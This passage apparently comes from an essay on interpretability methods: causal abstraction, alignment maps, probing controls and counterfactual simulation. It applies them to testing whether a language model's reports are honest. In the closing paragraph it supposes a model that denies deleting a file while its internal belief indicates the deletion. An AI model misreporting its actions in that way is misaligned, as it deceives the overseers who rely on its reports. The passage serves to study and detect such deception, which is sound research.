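Philosophers had a similar dispute decades earlier about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. On a simple account, an object runs a program if someone can match the object's successive states to the program's steps. A rock passes through many slightly different states as it warms in the sun, and someone could match those states to the steps of any program, so on this account the rock runs any program. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made the best-known arguments of this kind, which philosophers call triviality arguments.

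David Chalmers replied in 1996 with "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" He proposed that an object implements a program only if it has separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, and these parts affect one another as the program's rules require. The rock fails this test because its labels describe only what happened to it, and don't determine what would have happened if one part had been in a different state.

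Causal abstraction has much the same requirements as Chalmers's account, and the lookup table meets them. It has a separate coordinate for each variable and an entry for every hypothetical case that a swap can create. Geiger and colleagues therefore interpret the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, one that probably affects every causal account of computation that philosophers had proposed.

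They still accept the permissive definition. On their view, a causal explanation should let people control a system and predict what would happen if things were different, and the lookup table does both. It specifies which activations to write to get any result the algorithm predicts, and it lets someone change one variable while leaving the others alone. They compare the theorem to more optimistic results, such as Richens and Everitt's proof that a capable agent must have a model of its environment. Those results also guarantee that some internal structure exists without restricting how the agent encodes it.

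This defence is less useful for a safety case than for a theory of computation, because a developer wants to know what produces a report when nobody intervenes, and a table that someone else filled in doesn't show that.

Geiger and colleagues' own remedy is to ask that a good explanation also predict new cases, because people almost never want to explain only behaviour they have already observed. Suppose a child solves the equality task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces. A lookup table makes no prediction about arrows until someone adds entries for them. If the child fails with arrows, the state that seemed to represent "the same" represented at most "the same expression".

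### Evidence for and against linear encoding

The simplest way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to allow only linear maps. A rotation can't assign arbitrary activations to each new pair of coordinates. There is also reason to expect networks to encode variables linearly, because their layers mostly begin by taking weighted sums and can easily use a variable stored along a direction.

Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear encodings of many things, including arithmetic, sentiment, facts, the state of a game and whether a statement is true. The list is less impressive than it sounds because all of those studies looked only for linear encodings, so they may have missed variables that are encoded in other ways.

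The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and others trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector. For example, a network might store "A then B" as a + 0.1b and "B then A" as b + 0.1a. Replacing the second symbol of "A then B" with the second symbol of "B then A" should give "A then A", or 1.1a. No linear swap between these two states produces that vector, because both positions use the same directions and differ only in size, but a non-linear map can separate them.

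The evidence from transformers is harder to interpret. Li and others trained a small transformer on moves in the board game Othello and concluded that it represented the board non-linearly. Nanda and others later found a linear representation by asking whether a piece belonged to the player about to move instead of whether it was black or white. The problem in that case was the original high-level variable. Engels and others found that language models place the days of the week on a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they place numbers on a helix. A circle is curved, but it lies in a plane, and a linear map can copy the whole plane.

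*Parasite Features* treats findings like these as growing evidence against purely linear encoding and recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail. It also shows that even linear maps can produce parasite features, which link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one experiment, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were less prone to such errors but failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more expressive map.

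Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss what the network uses, while unrestricted maps can be made to fit any claim. Both errors are dangerous when testing for honesty. A developer who uses only rotations might find no trace of a belief that the network stores in some other way. A developer who keeps trying more flexible maps until the honest model fits will eventually succeed with any network that gives the right answers.

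### Controls borrowed from probing

Researchers had the same problem with probes. A probe that is a large network can learn a task from whatever information the activations contain, so its success is weak evidence of how the original network organises that information. Researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be, but several of the controls they used for probes also work for alignment maps.

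The most direct control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network of the same design. In the Pythia experiment, the non-linear maps fitted the untrained models perfectly, so a good fit with such maps isn't evidence of something the model learned in training. But subtracting the untrained model's score from the trained model's doesn't measure what training added. For the smallest Pythia models the difference would be negative, because the maps fitted the trained versions less well.

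In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a different control: training the probe on random labels. If a probe can learn that "table" is a verb and "run" a preposition, it is memorising words rather than reading grammar from the activations. Arora and others adapted this control to causal abstraction in 2024. A developer could similarly assign each log a random belief and train the map to produce matching reports. If the training succeeds, the map has enough capacity to memorise whatever beliefs the developer assigns.

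Random labels don't detect every bad map. The maps for the untrained equality networks worked on new objects, so they must have learned a rule and not only memorized examples. Random labels follow no rule, so such a map might fail to learn them and so pass the control, even though it does the comparison itself. An untrained network is a better test for this fault.

Other proposals measure complexity. In 2020 Pimentel and others suggested reporting the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and Voita and Titov suggested counting how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help. Sutter and colleagues' results for the 410-million-parameter model show why such a curve is informative. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The fit at each stage depended on the map:

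| Map | When it fitted the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfectly throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Nearly throughout, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfectly, but only later in training |
| Linear | Almost perfectly once training was complete |

The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the variable is therefore linear, but say that they can't justify it formally. Nobody has a principled rule for how much extra complexity in the map a given gain in IIA justifies. A developer can still usefully compare the honest model with its rivals by fitting them all with the same series of maps. If a rival fits with a simple rotation and the honest model needs eight non-linear layers, the honest model's high IIA is poor evidence.

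A stricter control is to run the map search on networks whose algorithm is known and see whether it rejects the wrong algorithm. Gupta and colleagues did much the same for circuit searches. Khanzadeh and colleagues made 20 networks with known algorithms for experiments on images of digits, by training each internal reading of a digit to follow one of four rules chosen at random.

Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind with three pairs of objects (x1 and x2, x3 and x4, x5 and x6). The answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair matches. Two algorithms compute this answer. One computes "the first two pairs match" and "the last two pairs match", and answers "true" if either holds. The other computes "the middle pair matches" and "at least one outer pair matches", and answers "true" if both hold. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to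 build each algorithm into the second layer of a network.

With linear maps, the built-in algorithm scored almost perfectly in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks. This is good evidence for preferring linear maps when the variables are linear, as they were by construction in these networks, but it doesn't help a developer who doesn't know how a language model stores its belief about a file.

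### Predicting new cases

The lookup table in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it needs an entry for every pair of inputs. A map should therefore work on inputs that weren't used to fit it. Ordinary test data aren't enough to check this, because when Sutter and colleagues tested their Pythia maps on new sentences, the maps for untrained models still scored perfectly.

When the test sentences contained only new names, even the complex maps no longer worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map did fairly well. The alignments that Wu and colleagues found in a random network also failed transfer tests. But testing on new inputs doesn't reveal every bad map. The test with six objects used random vectors as the objects, so the test data contained new ones, and the non-linear maps still made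 the wrong algorithm fit.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a causal variable helps to predict something other than the results of swaps. They tried to predict which questions Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change that shouldn't matter, such as showing prices in lira instead of dollars. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

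1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly, and use DAS to locate the high-level variable on them.
2. Run the model on a new question and save the part of its activations that holds the variable.
3. Copy this part into runs on several of the original questions.
4. Count how often the resulting answers are the ones the high-level model predicts. If most of them are, predict that the model has answered the new question correctly.

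The method needs no examples of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues compared it with the model's own confidence and with a probe on the last token of the prompt, which they trained on right and wrong answers. The scores below are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance:

| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence (best version) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in a range, different currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
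| Who received something, names from another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Because the probe doesn't use a causal variable, it can fail when the setting changes. On the price task, it scored 0.96 before the currency changed, higher than counterfactual simulation's 0.91, but fell to 0.63 afterward.

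The advantage depends on having a good high-level model. On unmodified exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79 and plain confidence scored 0.81. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because questions about law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so the high-level model describes very little of how the network answers them.

A high IIA didn't guarantee good predictions either. Some sites in early layers had a strong causal effect but were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly, probably because the model computes the variables at those sites properly even when its final answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues recommend choosing between sites with similar IIA by how well each site predicts new behaviour. All their maps were linear, so the study doesn't show whether a flexible map with the same IIA would have predicted worse.

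A developer could adapt the method to test honesty. Suppose that in a new session the model denies deleting a file. The developer copies the model's belief B from that session into calm runs, where its reports are known to follow B. If the model now answers "yes, deleted" in those runs, its denial conflicts with the state that normally determines its reports. The developer can detect this conflict without knowing what happened to the file, but the alignment map has to work in the new session. As in any test of the honest model against its rival, the calm runs also have to include cases in which B and the evaluator's judgement differ. Otherwise, the test might not flag a denial that the evaluator would believe.
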